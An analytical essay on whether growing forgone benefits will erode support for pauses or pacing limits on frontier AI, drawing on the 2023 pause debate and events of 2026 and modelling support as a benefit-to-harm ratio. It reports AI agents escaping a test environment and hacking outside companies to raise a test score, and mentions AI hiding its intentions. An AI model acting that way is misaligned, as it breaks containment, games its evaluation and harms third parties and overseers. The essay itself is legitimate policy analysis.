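# The rising opportunity cost of limiting frontier AI

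## The dispute and the terms it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A limit on it is any rule or agreement that holds AI development below the speed or level it would otherwise reach. People who want a limit mostly fear that nobody will be able to control the systems developers build, or that criminals and hostile states will use them. A country that holds AI back gives up whatever the stronger systems would have produced. This loss is the limit's opportunity cost, and it grows every year if AI becomes more valuable every year. The dispute is over whether a limit therefore gets harder to keep, because the people who live under it give up more each year.

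Some people expect governments and voters to abandon a limit on frontier AI once the benefits it sacrifices grow large enough. They contrast AI with an oil embargo, where they say the value of what is given up stays roughly stable. Their opponents reply that AI's dangers come from the same capabilities as its benefits, so the public will see the dangers grow too and will keep supporting the limit. Others think the size of the sacrifice depends largely on how the limit is designed, and that a well-drafted one need not give up very much.

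### Kinds of limit

A pause stops capability gains for a time, while pacing only slows them. A compute cap limits the computing power that developers may use to train models or do AI research. A waiting period is a required delay between building a stronger model and using it to build the next one. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, which then do the same.

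In practice, the ways of limiting AI overlap. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, summarised an online debate about pausing AI and found some agreement that a successful pause would limit computing power. Governments would ban models that took more computing power to train than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They would track high-performance chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed outside the agreement. Smaller models, and new uses of existing ones, would remain legal or come under a regulator. The participants disagreed on nearly everything else, including what "pause" meant. Some meant a halt just before dangerous AI arrives, and others meant a halt until governments have set up a regulator. A few wanted a total stop, which Alexander thought might gain a few decades, and some wanted no pause at all.

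*Deconfusing Pauses*, a post on the same website, distinguishes between slowing AI development to allow time for technical safety work and new rules, and a moratorium meant to prevent human-level general AI over the long term. Slowing has precedents in existing governance, but a moratorium would need unprecedented international cooperation.

More recently, Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls all such limits "capability restraint". Carlsmith works at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. He uses "red-lighting" for halting all further progress and "green-lighting" for approving the next step once developers have made it suitably safe. The distinction affects the opportunity cost, because a country that only red-lights forgoes every improvement for as long as the limit lasts, while one that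 also green-lights gets some of them, though later.

### Cost, danger and fatigue

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative the chooser gives up. For a limit on AI, this cost builds up year by year. The forgone benefit is the amount for a single year, the difference between what AI would have yielded that year without the limit and what it yields under it.

This gap is smaller than the total value of AI, because during a pause people keep the models they already have and firms go on learning how to use them. On the first day of a pause, the forgone benefit is close to zero, however valuable AI has become. Suppose AI yields 2% of GDP when a pause begins and would have yielded 3% a year later without the pause, but better use of existing models raises the actual yield to 2.4%. The forgone benefit in that year is 0.6% of GDP. Quoting the full 3% as the cost of the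 pause would overstate it fivefold.

Visible danger is harm or risk from AI that voters and officials can see and believe. Many risks may not be visible in this sense. A flaw known only to a developer's engineers may matter a great deal for safety, but it doesn't increase public support for limits.

Enforcement fatigue is the gradual loss of will among governments to keep enforcing a costly restriction. A limit can also fail because governments lack the means to enforce it. Carlsmith notes that research on better training methods is harder to monitor than access to chips, and that as the methods improve, any computing power that escapes the limit becomes more potent. Each kind of failure makes the other more likely. Alexander expects that once people can train strong models on a laptop, governments "won't have the stomach" for the measures enforcement would then require, and that people who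 would happily ban frontier AI will stop supporting the ban when it interferes with their own computers.

A limit that collapses may also leave the world worse off than before. Chips keep improving during a pause, so when it ends, developers can immediately train much larger models, and progress that would have been gradual happens in a jump. Alexander and others call this a compute overhang. Anyone who expects support for a limit to run out after a few years has to count this risk against adopting it.

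### The exchange of September 2023

The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, a collection of posts on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, is probably the earliest plain statement of the dispute. It followed an open letter, signed by thousands of AI scientists, that asked AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. According to *Pause For Thought*, everyone involved in the debate believed that AI was dangerous, but the organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month pause as such. Much of the disagreement was about what a pause would do and how long one could last.

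On 25 September 2023 an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab posted an argument for a conditional pause. Development would continue until a model crossed a risk threshold on standard tests, for instance by showing that it could copy itself and keep running without human help. Development would then stop until the developer could show that the risk would not arise. The alternative was an immediate pause at the level of GPT-4.

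One of the researcher's reasons for preferring the later pause was political. As models improved and the evidence of risk became clearer, the will to pause should grow, and the expected length of the pause should grow with it. The dangers of GPT-5 would create more support for a pause than those of GPT-4 had. The researcher said they were very uncertain about this. They also noted that a world that paused at GPT-4 would probably be unusually worried, and its pause might last a long time for that reason alone. Their claim was that, for a given level of worry, a pause that begins later would last longer than one that begins now.

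Aaron Scher disagreed with the argument in a comment collected in *All of Aaron_Scher's Comments + Replies*. Scher had posted an essay in the same debate two days before the researcher did, and its title called the advantage of getting dangerous AI later "not obvious". The comment proposed that the length of a pause depends in part on the ratio of the opportunity cost of another day of pausing to the risk of catastrophe from ending the pause. Scher expected both to grow, since misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) would become more dangerous while society got more value out of AI. Scher did not claim to know which would grow faster, but would not have been surprised if the opportunity cost "shot up a ton".

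Scher thought it reasonable to expect that a future fivefold scale-up of AI systems could automate an additional 1–7% of a nation's economy, and that delaying this by a month would be a huge loss. If we generously assume that automating a share of the economy raises output by the same share, a month's delay would cost a twelfth of that, or roughly 0.1% to 0.6% of one year's GDP. That is a lot of money, but Scher gave no derivation for the range and was openly unsure how much value each further step would add. GPT-6.5 might add little even if GPT-6, then a future model, added a great deal.

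The number was less important than Scher's remark that decisions depend on what the relevant decision makers think the costs and benefits are, not on the true values. A forecaster may expect enormous growth and conclude that a pause today would delay all of it, but if officials don't expect that growth, it gives them no reason to oppose the pause. Scher therefore gave the opposite advice to the researcher's, because a long pause is "way easier" early on an exponential, before AI has become valuable, than it will be later. Scher also expected competition between AI developers to get steadily worse.

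The researcher agreed that perceived opportunity cost mattered, and said it was a large part of why they were uncertain. They still guessed that clearer risks would be the bigger factor, because risk aversion drives policy much more than worry about lost economic opportunity does, and gave the COVID lockdowns as an example. They worried more that governments might come to see powerful AI as integral to national security, though they thought international agreements could overcome this.

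The lockdown example shows that governments will accept enormous economic losses, within weeks, when they face a danger they can count in daily deaths. It is much weaker evidence that they will keep accepting such losses. Most governments had dropped their lockdowns within about two years, which is shorter than many of the limits now under discussion for AI. The virus also kept making people ill throughout, so the danger stayed in view, whereas a limit on AI that works well will prevent the harms that would have reminded people why they wanted it.

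Scher and the researcher were arguing about when to start a pause, which leaves open what happens to support once it is in force. The researcher's argument relies on stronger models appearing and frightening people. During a pause, no stronger models appear in the countries that comply, so further alarm has to come from models already in use, countries outside the agreement, or research. The researcher may be right that a later pause would start with more support, but we would still know little about whether that support would last. Scher's argument has a related difficulty. Nobody can observe what an unbuilt model would have produced, so once a limit takes hold, both halves of the ratio are guesses about what would have happened without it.

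The researcher also argued that a conditional pause is easier to put in place because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing, a point Scher's comment did not address. In terms of opportunity cost, adopting the rule forgoes no benefit until a model crosses the threshold. Carlsmith's case for "building the brakes", by which he means acquiring the option to restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows the need, has the same attraction. He also thinks political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. But once someone exercises the option, Scher's ratio applies in full.

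### A yardstick

With small changes the ratio can serve as a rough yardstick for the whole dispute. Count in years instead of days, and express both sides in money. Let B be the forgone benefit per year, as voters and officials perceive it, and let H be the harm per year that they believe the limit averts. Then

R = B / H

and support for the limit fails, by assumption, when R passes 1.

Catastrophe is hard to express in money. One way is to multiply its perceived probability by the loss it would cause. Suppose officials believe that a limit lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points a year, and that the catastrophe would be equivalent to losing ten years of GDP. Then H is 1% of GDP a year. If an incident leads them to revise the 0.1 points to 0.2, H doubles even though the technology hasn't changed.

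Now let perceived forgone benefit grow by a factor a each year and perceived harm averted by a factor b. R is then multiplied by a/b each year, so that after t years

R(t) = R(0) × (a/b)^t

If R starts below 1 and a is larger than b, R reaches 1 after ln(1/R(0)) / ln(a/b) years. If a equals b, R stays constant. If a is smaller than b, R falls and the limit gets easier to keep.

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Forgone benefit starts at 0.5% of GDP and grows by 60% a year. Harm averted starts at 1% of GDP, so R starts at 0.5.

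| Yearly growth in perceived harm averted | R is multiplied each year by | R reaches 1 after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.60 | 1.5 years |
| 20% | 1.33 | 2.4 years |
| 40% | 1.14 | 5.2 years |
| 50% | 1.07 | 10.7 years |
| 60% | 1.00 | never |

If perceived danger stays constant, the limit loses its support in about a year and a half. If it grows by 40% a year, the limit lasts a little over five years, and if it grows as fast as the forgone benefit, the limit lasts indefinitely. Raising that growth rate from zero to 20% extends the limit by less than a year, while raising it from 40% to 50% extends it by more than five. This makes the dispute hard to settle with data, since nobody can measure the growth of perceived danger to within ten percentage points.

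In the 40% case, the forgone benefits and the harm people believe the limit averts have both reached about 5.7% of GDP when R hits 1. People abandon the limit even though they believe it averts nearly six times as much harm as they thought at the start. Testing the view that forgone benefits wear a limit down therefore requires evidence about how fast the two grow relative to each other, since rising alarm alone can't refute it and rising economic value alone can't establish it.

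The starting point also affects how long the limit lasts, by an amount that depends on the growth rates. Doubling the initial perceived danger, so that R begins at 0.25, extends the limit by 1.5 years if danger then stays constant, or by 5.2 years if it grows by 40% a year.

Constant growth rates are a simplification that only makes sense over a short span. At 60% a year, the forgone benefit in this example would equal all of GDP in a little over eleven years.

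### What the ratio leaves out

Using R assumes that a country decides like one person weighing a total. In politics, it also matters who bears the losses. AI developers and their investors know what a limit costs them and can hire lobbyists to make their case. A patient who would have benefited from an undiscovered drug does not know it, so they will not complain to a legislator. Some voters would not count the forgone benefit as a loss. For example, a worker who expects AI to take their job may welcome slower automation. The B that influences policy could therefore be much larger or much smaller than the national total.

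Governments won't necessarily abandon a limit when R reaches 1. A cautious government might keep a limit going at R = 2, while one that fears a military rival might abandon it at 0.7. An international agreement may therefore last only until the first indispensable member leaves. In the example with danger growing by 40% a year, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.7 means the limit fails after about 2.5 years instead of 5.2. One departure can then cause others. The remaining countries' restraint averts less harm because the danger now comes from elsewhere, and they give up more because they are falling behind. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, made a similar point in a passage that Alexander quotes, saying that political pressure to lift a pause mounts as the countries outside it catch up.

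Finally, smooth growth is a poor description of how opinion moves. An accident or attack could multiply perceived danger several times in a week, and the effect could then fade. Perceived benefits can also jump, for example if a country outside the agreement announces a cure for a common disease. Institutions can also slow change. A limit that comes up for renewal every five years can survive a period with R above 1 if no vote falls due during it, and some restrictions seem to survive on inertia. According to Alexander, Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate, feared that a pause on AI would be too hard to end, and pointed to moratoria that began as temporary measures and became permanent, including the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and various bans on genetic engineering.

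## The case that forgone benefits will wear a limit down

Matthew Barnett, who worried in the 2023 debate that a pause would be too hard to end, criticises a common defence of limits in his 2026 essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*. Advocates of a pause often say that they favour technology and economic growth and make an exception only for AI, because its risks are unique. Barnett expects this to sound less credible as AI accounts for a larger share of growth. Someone can oppose one technology among hundreds and still favour growth in general, but if AI comes to supply nearly all innovation and most of the improvement in living standards, opposing it means opposing most growth.

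He likens a pause on AI today to a pause on electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but stopping it would have threatened progress on most of the others. In a Federal Reserve (2026) speech, the governor Michael Barr made a similar comparison, saying that AI looked increasingly likely to become a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine, electricity and the personal computer. Such technologies spread widely and keep improving.

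Barnett also disputes the reason for the exception. He argues that AI may end our world as farming ended the hunter-gatherers' world, without ending everything of value, because the AI systems that come after us will matter too. Few voters are likely to accept this, but the argument about growth doesn't depend on it. The risk that AI could kill everyone, which electricity never posed, is a reason to accept a large sacrifice, but it doesn't make the sacrifice any smaller.

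Barnett's claim is about the credibility of an argument, and laws often stay in force after the arguments for them lose credibility. To predict that a limit will fail, his side also needs to forecast growth and explain how forgone growth creates political pressure.

### The growth premise

Barnett cites simple growth models in which AI that can replace human labour raises the growth rate at least tenfold. In a standard model, output depends on machines and workers, and a shortage of workers limits it. If a third of national income goes to the owners of machines, doubling the machines but not the workers raises output by only about 26%. If AI can do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines also doubles the workforce, and output doubles. The extra output pays for more machines, so growth no longer depends on population. If AI also does research, the machines improve faster. A tenfold rise would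 take world economic growth from about 3% a year to 30%, so the economy would double in under three years instead of 23.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues similarly in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He reasons that if AI can do most cognitive tasks far better than people, it could make growth extremely rapid by speeding up science and business operations.

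The size of the forgone benefits depends heavily on whether AI can do all tasks or only most of them. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) compares the economy to a car in which some parts could handle 300 miles an hour but others limit its top speed. Software spending is about 2% of the US economy, so even free software would raise output without causing explosive growth.

Suppose that every product needs a fixed mix of tasks, so the tasks AI can't do are a bottleneck. Suppose also that workers can do any of those remaining tasks, and that energy and materials don't run short. If AI does half the tasks for free and all the workers move to the other half, output doubles and then stops rising. If AI does 90% of the tasks, output reaches ten times its original level, and at 95% it reaches twenty times. Going from 90% to 95% therefore adds ten times as much output as automating the first half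 did.

This arithmetic partly supports Barnett. The IMF (2025) called AI's contribution to productivity modest so far and noted that steam and electricity also needed new ways of organising work before they raised productivity much. The bottleneck model also predicts modest early gains, so they don't show that later gains will be small. Limiting AI late could mean forgoing far more than limiting it early. But runaway growth requires AI that can do practically everything, including physical work, and Barnett's comparison with halting technology itself assumes that AI gets most of the way to that point. At least one reader of his essay also doubted that a halt would stop growth from accelerating.

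Under the weaker premise that growth would not be explosive, the sacrifice still rises, but the limit need not collapse. Suppose that a limit takes half a percentage point off annual growth. After one year the economy is 0.5% smaller than it would have been, and after ten years it is about 5% smaller. The forgone benefit doubles between the first year and the second, but rises by only about 11% between the ninth and the tenth. If perceived danger rises by a steady 20% a year, it grows faster than the forgone benefit after the sixth year. The ratio R therefore rises at first and then falls, so a limit is hard to keep early on but becomes easier to keep if it lasts six years.

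### The glittering prize

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei made a political version of the argument. He complained that US policymakers had largely rejected even chip export controls and "judicious regulation", because trillions of dollars a year can be made from AI. "This is the trap: AI is so powerful, such a glittering prize," he wrote, that civilization finds it "very difficult" to "impose any restraints on it at all". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called this his bleakest passage. Quartz, a business news site, agreed with him about the trap but added that he was in it himself and was earning revenue from AI.

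Amodei was writing about imposing restraints, which is a different problem from keeping them. He had another reason for calling a substantial slowdown "untenable". If companies in democratic countries slowed down, he argued, authoritarian countries would keep going, and nobody could persuade them to stop. A country might abandon a limit for that reason even if the limit deprived its own citizens of nothing. A treaty with reliable inspections would deal with the fear of rivals, but it would do little to satisfy voters who want the growth or the cures.

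By June, Anthropic wanted the option of slowing or pausing AI development, though not alone, Quartz (2026) reported. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slowing the improvement of AI models. He still thought AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, so he expected no less benefit from it, but he now saw more danger because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had hacked another company. Anthropic was then preparing for a possible stock market debut, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

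Less than eight months after describing the trap, the same person judged that the danger outweighed the prize. He is only one executive, and he asked for pacing, not a halt, but his change of judgement counts against treating the trap as a law of politics.

### How the pressure would build

Neither Matthew Barnett nor Amodei explains in detail how growing benefits would wear down a limit already in force. Peter Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of restraint, supplies some of the missing steps. His paper *The Closing Window* (2026), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists social dependence and investors' expectations among the things that could make restraint politically difficult.

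In outline, the argument is that AI use spreads until people can't easily work without it, and each new model leads them to expect more of the next. Patients and their families learn that a treatment might have come sooner. Pension funds buy AI shares and governments plan budgets on the assumption that progress will continue. Each time the limit comes up for renewal, the officials defending it have to justify a larger sacrifice than the time before.

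Dependence is the easiest of these to believe, but it mostly concerns AI already in use. *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar problem inside organisations. A hospital or bank may keep the legal right to switch off an AI system but be unable to do so because it has no workable alternative. Backup systems and staff who remember how to do the work make switching off less disruptive.

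None of this is an obstacle to a ban on stronger models if people can keep using the ones they have, and Peter Barnett recommends allowing that for this reason. This could fail if inspectors could not tell whether chips were running an old model or training a new one. He says states might have to turn the chips off as a last resort. The limit would then take away models people use every day, and their dependence on those models would count fully against it.

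Before a limit, people believe claims about the next model, which nobody has used, because they have watched each model outdo the last. In an Anthropic survey of 130 employees in March 2026, reported by Quartz, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much as they would without it. People with that experience will readily believe large claims about the next model. During a limit, people stop seeing such improvements. Companies can still promise benefits, but their evidence gets older each year. Only the forgone benefit that people perceive affects votes, and it may level off while the true one keeps rising.

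The loss should be most vivid in medicine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made deaths during a delay part of a formal argument about when to build advanced AI. Amodei says he feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he can name his father as a victim of delay only because the cure eventually came. If a limit prevents a discovery, nobody can say which patients the discovery would have saved. AIDS patients in the 1980s fought American regulators for access to experimental drugs, but those drugs already existed and the patients knew what they were called.

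The drug pipeline also delays the point at which anyone could notice the lost benefits. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes 7–8 years to get through the American or European regulatory process. At that pace, a drug that a stronger model would have found in the first year of a limit would not have reached pharmacies until about the eighth. A five-year limit could end before any approved medicine was missing because of it. Amodei wants faster approvals and thinks AI can speed up trials, and if he is right, the loss would appear sooner. Even so, medical losses are a weak source of pressure on a limit in its early years, when the other pressures are supposed to be building.

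Financial losses arrive much faster, because share prices depend on profits that investors expect years from now. In the simplest valuation formula,

P = D / (r − g)

where P is the share price, D is next year's dividend, r is the return that investors demand and g is the rate at which they expect dividends to grow. If r is 8% and g is 5%, the share sells for about 33 times its dividend. If a limit lowers g to 3%, the price falls to 20 times the dividend, a drop of 40%. Shareholders take that loss as soon as the market believes in the limit, long before anyone could have used the missing models.

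The fall in AI share prices that a limit would cause makes the limit hard to adopt, and harder the longer governments wait, since more people's savings will be in AI shares by then. It does less to wear down an existing limit, because people who buy after the fall pay a price that already reflects the limit and lose nothing more when governments renew it. But if investors expect the limit to end soon, prices still include some of the growth they hope for, and each renewal disappoints shareholders again.

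Physical investment makes it somewhat harder to change course. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, notes that long-lived, expensive infrastructure is costly to change. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worried that data centers already supplied so much of US growth that they tied the government's political interests to the finances of large technology companies. But people can easily exaggerate what the country would lose under a limit. Matthew Yglesias, a political commentator, objects to subtracting data-center construction from GDP growth and treating the remainder as what growth would have been without it. In a market economy, many of the builders and much of the money would have gone to other projects.

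Government budgets could come to put more pressure on a limit than share prices do. Amodei suggests that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, taxes on the relevant companies could help pay for a basic income. Workers who lost their jobs to AI, and who might otherwise support a limit, would then depend on AI profits for their income. Those payments could grow every year, so a limit would cost the recipients more at each renewal. No scheme on that scale exists yet, but one would fit the wearing-down argument better than anything in today's economy.

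The last step, the renewal itself, assumes that talk of lost wealth moves voters. President Trump has tested this in the United States, although he was talking about data centers and no national limit on AI was in force. In August 2026 he told Americans to embrace data centers or end up "backwards and poor", in the words of The National's *'Let data reign'* (2026). In September he called them "the oil of the next 20 to 25 years", according to The Jerusalem Post's *'China, Democrats hoax'*, and warned voters not to "kill the golden goose", according to Roytburg's *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026). That same month, Stan's *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (2026) cited polling in which 47% of Republicans opposed data centers.

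So a president's warnings about lost wealth had failed to persuade nearly half of his own party. Data centers are hard for him to promote, since people living nearby may blame them for high electricity bills while the profits go elsewhere. The promise of a cancer treatment might persuade more people. Still, the poll is a reason to doubt that a larger sacrifice automatically makes a limit harder to defend.

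### Missing what nobody has had

Psychologists have long found that losing something usually bothers people more than failing to gain it. The benefits of an unbuilt model are gains that people fail to get, so they might hardly notice missing them, as the history of electricity suggests. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. A ban on electric power in 1880 would have taken almost nothing out of anyone's home, and people in 1890 would not have known to miss the refrigerator, even though the forgone benefits would eventually have been enormous.

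People are more likely to miss a benefit once others have it. In the mid-1930s, about nine in ten American city homes had electricity, compared with about one farm in ten, and farm families could see what they were missing whenever they went to town. A limit on AI that leaves out a country able to develop frontier systems could create the same contrast across a border. If that country cured a common disease, patients elsewhere would know what they had gone without because of the limit.

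Trump also treated AI as a contest between countries when he said "Whoever wins AI wins", as reported in ABC7 New York's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026). Voters can see the loss when their country falls behind a rival, without having to imagine a model that nobody has built. If every country able to build frontier AI kept to the same limit, voters would have no country ahead of theirs to compare with, and the forgone benefits could grow for years with few people noticing.

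## The case that visible danger will keep support for a limit

People who expect support for a limit to last agree that AI will become more valuable, but argue that the same capabilities will make it more dangerous. A model that can find hidden flaws in a company's software can help the company fix them or help a criminal break in. An agent that can work for days without supervision saves its owner a lot of labour, but if it pursues the wrong goal, it can do harm for days before anyone notices. An oil embargo is different because oil doesn't become more dangerous the longer it is kept off the market.

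In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI's benefits and risks have the same source. AI captures the power of cognition, he says, so it can do great good and great harm, much as the human mind can. If voters and officials notice the harm as well as the good, their demand for a limit should grow along with the temptation to drop it.

### How closely danger follows value

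Benefits and dangers can grow at different rates even if both come from AI's capability. Suppose that capability doubles every year and the forgone benefit B doubles with it. Each year's agents might also succeed at harmful acts twice as often and do twice as much damage each time. The harm averted, H, would then quadruple every year, and the ratio R would halve.

Safeguards, by contrast, raise R. If benefits and potential harm both double in a year, but developers go from blocking 90% of the harm to blocking 95%, the harm that gets through stays the same and R doubles. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and says the right choices by developers and governments can make the risks very small. He also expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI.

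If he is right, support for a limit might fade because the danger had faded, and few people would regret that. A worse case is that safeguards stop the small failures people see but would not stop a large one that has not happened yet. Perceived harm would then fall while the true risk kept rising, and voters could drop the limit just when they needed it.

### What Matthew Barnett expected in 2023

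Matthew Barnett, whose 2026 essay supplies much of the opposing case, predicted in the 2023 debate that alarm about AI would grow. He observed that hardly anyone in the AI risk community had demanded immediate strict regulation before 2022, but that such demands were common a year or so later. The main changes were that AI had improved and more people were paying attention to it. He inferred that as AI improved further, more people would call for regulation and would demand more of it. He also expected public attention to AI's risks to grow roughly in proportion to how impressive the systems became, and eventually to exceed attention to climate change or inflation.

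He feared that this might lead society to impose legal restrictions with no fixed end date that would hold advanced AI back for more than ten years, and he put the chance of that at 10% to 50%. He thought that even a pause that governments meant to be short would tend to continue, because nobody could prove that a new system was safe. Many people worry that an AI will hide its intentions, and passing a test can't fully settle that worry.

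Barnett also argued that the compute overhang could prolong a pause. Other participants treated the sudden jump in capability after a pause as a reason not to begin one. Barnett agreed that the jump was a danger, but pointed out that officials would see it coming and might keep extending the pause to avoid it. The jump would grow as they waited, so on this account a pause can create some of its own support even if no new incident occurs.

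He thought countries would still have an incentive to break the agreement, because any that did could become enormously rich. He compared the problem with tax havens, which persist because they are so lucrative for the countries that host them. As computing became cheaper, enforcement would have to reach more and more people. He concluded, with some uncertainty, that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state.

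Barnett expected both sides of the ratio to grow. In his scenario, alarm leads governments to adopt and extend the limit, and they have to police it ever more harshly because the reward for cheating keeps rising. He said the final outcome was not obvious. Evidence that alarm has grown therefore confirms a forecast he shares with people who favour limits, but it doesn't show whether governments would keep enforcing a limit.

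### Spring and summer 2026

The events of 2026 are the closest thing to a test of this argument so far, because AI's commercial value and alarm about the technology both rose within a few months. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Software companies would pay well for that skill, but the news also pushed the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry for the first time.

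On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* appeared a few days later. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he asked the government to require testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and said that tougher rules might be necessary if AI became more of a threat. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) summarised his reasons for asking for more. For years, Anthropic and others had made only modest requests, such as transparency laws and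 chip export controls, because policymakers judged AI by what it could do at the time. Amodei now considered the evidence of its power and its risks "undeniable". This is one lobbyist's account of his own lobbying, but it fits the visible-danger view, which predicts that officials will become willing to listen as the models improve.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Modal Labs and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents had been trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, Axios reported. Among the responses to the events of 2026 described here, this is the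 only known case of a company stopping training, and the pause was a reaction to a specific breach rather than a lasting limit.

The same month, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, and said that intense competition prevented any company from slowing down alone. Many of them were asking for a limit on the product their salaries depended on. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording and that he had discussed the need for a slowdown with White House officials.

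### September: the chief executives agree

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on the weekend of 12–13 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of models. The second was the OpenAI incident, in which a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He thought that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over a large part of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

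He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but companies would take the time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it.

He also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so safety researchers would have had little to study. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, and he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

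This adds to the shared-source argument, because the harm that a limit averts depends both on how dangerous AI is and on what people can accomplish in the time they gain. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and a year of research would lower it to 4.9% if done on weak models but to 4% if done on strong ones. The year of delay is then worth ten times as much with strong models, although the initial danger is the same. H can therefore grow faster than the danger, at least until researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing models. Barnett expects extra time to help less as a pause grows longer, which becomes relevant at that point.

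Connor Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Altman and Elon Musk, agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing.

Martin attributed the sudden agreement to more than the July incident. Anthropic had just reported that some users had tried to get Claude's help with research that could aid in building biological weapons. A former Anthropic researcher had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and a senior colleague still at the company had echoed it. Martin also thought concern was growing because more people were using AI and could see for themselves how powerful it was. If so, everyday use makes warnings about stronger models easier to believe, but it also makes people depend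 on AI, which Peter Barnett expects to make restraint harder.

### What governments and companies agreed to

The US and Chinese governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents on 26 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington. They also agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of what the White House now calls "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that some people had compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it.

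On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee it all. None of these requires a company to develop AI more slowly.

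Under the accord, companies should also make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects that language to disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about models that had reached beyond their test environments. Ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its incident, the president had signed a document that addressed the problem. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

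Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the US and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The talks again included no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). The Straits Times also reported that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

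On 30 November, Amodei proposed a US law based on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and let embedded evaluators work inside the company. The law would also set a speed limit to keep recursive self-improvement from running its full course, and pace frontier development more generally. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei said it had taken other voluntary steps towards the framework, which it hoped to formalise over time. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that states should be free to go further than the federal law in most areas, and that companies that obey the law should not be shielded from lawsuits over harm they cause.

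### Rising demands, small commitments

After years of asking for transparency laws and export controls, Amodei asked for mandatory testing in June, slower development in September and legal speed limits in November. AI was becoming more valuable over the same period, and in September Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars. Several of the people with the most to gain from AI nevertheless became more willing to talk about slowing down. This favours the visible-danger view, because they should have become less willing if AI's rising value simply outweighed concern about danger.

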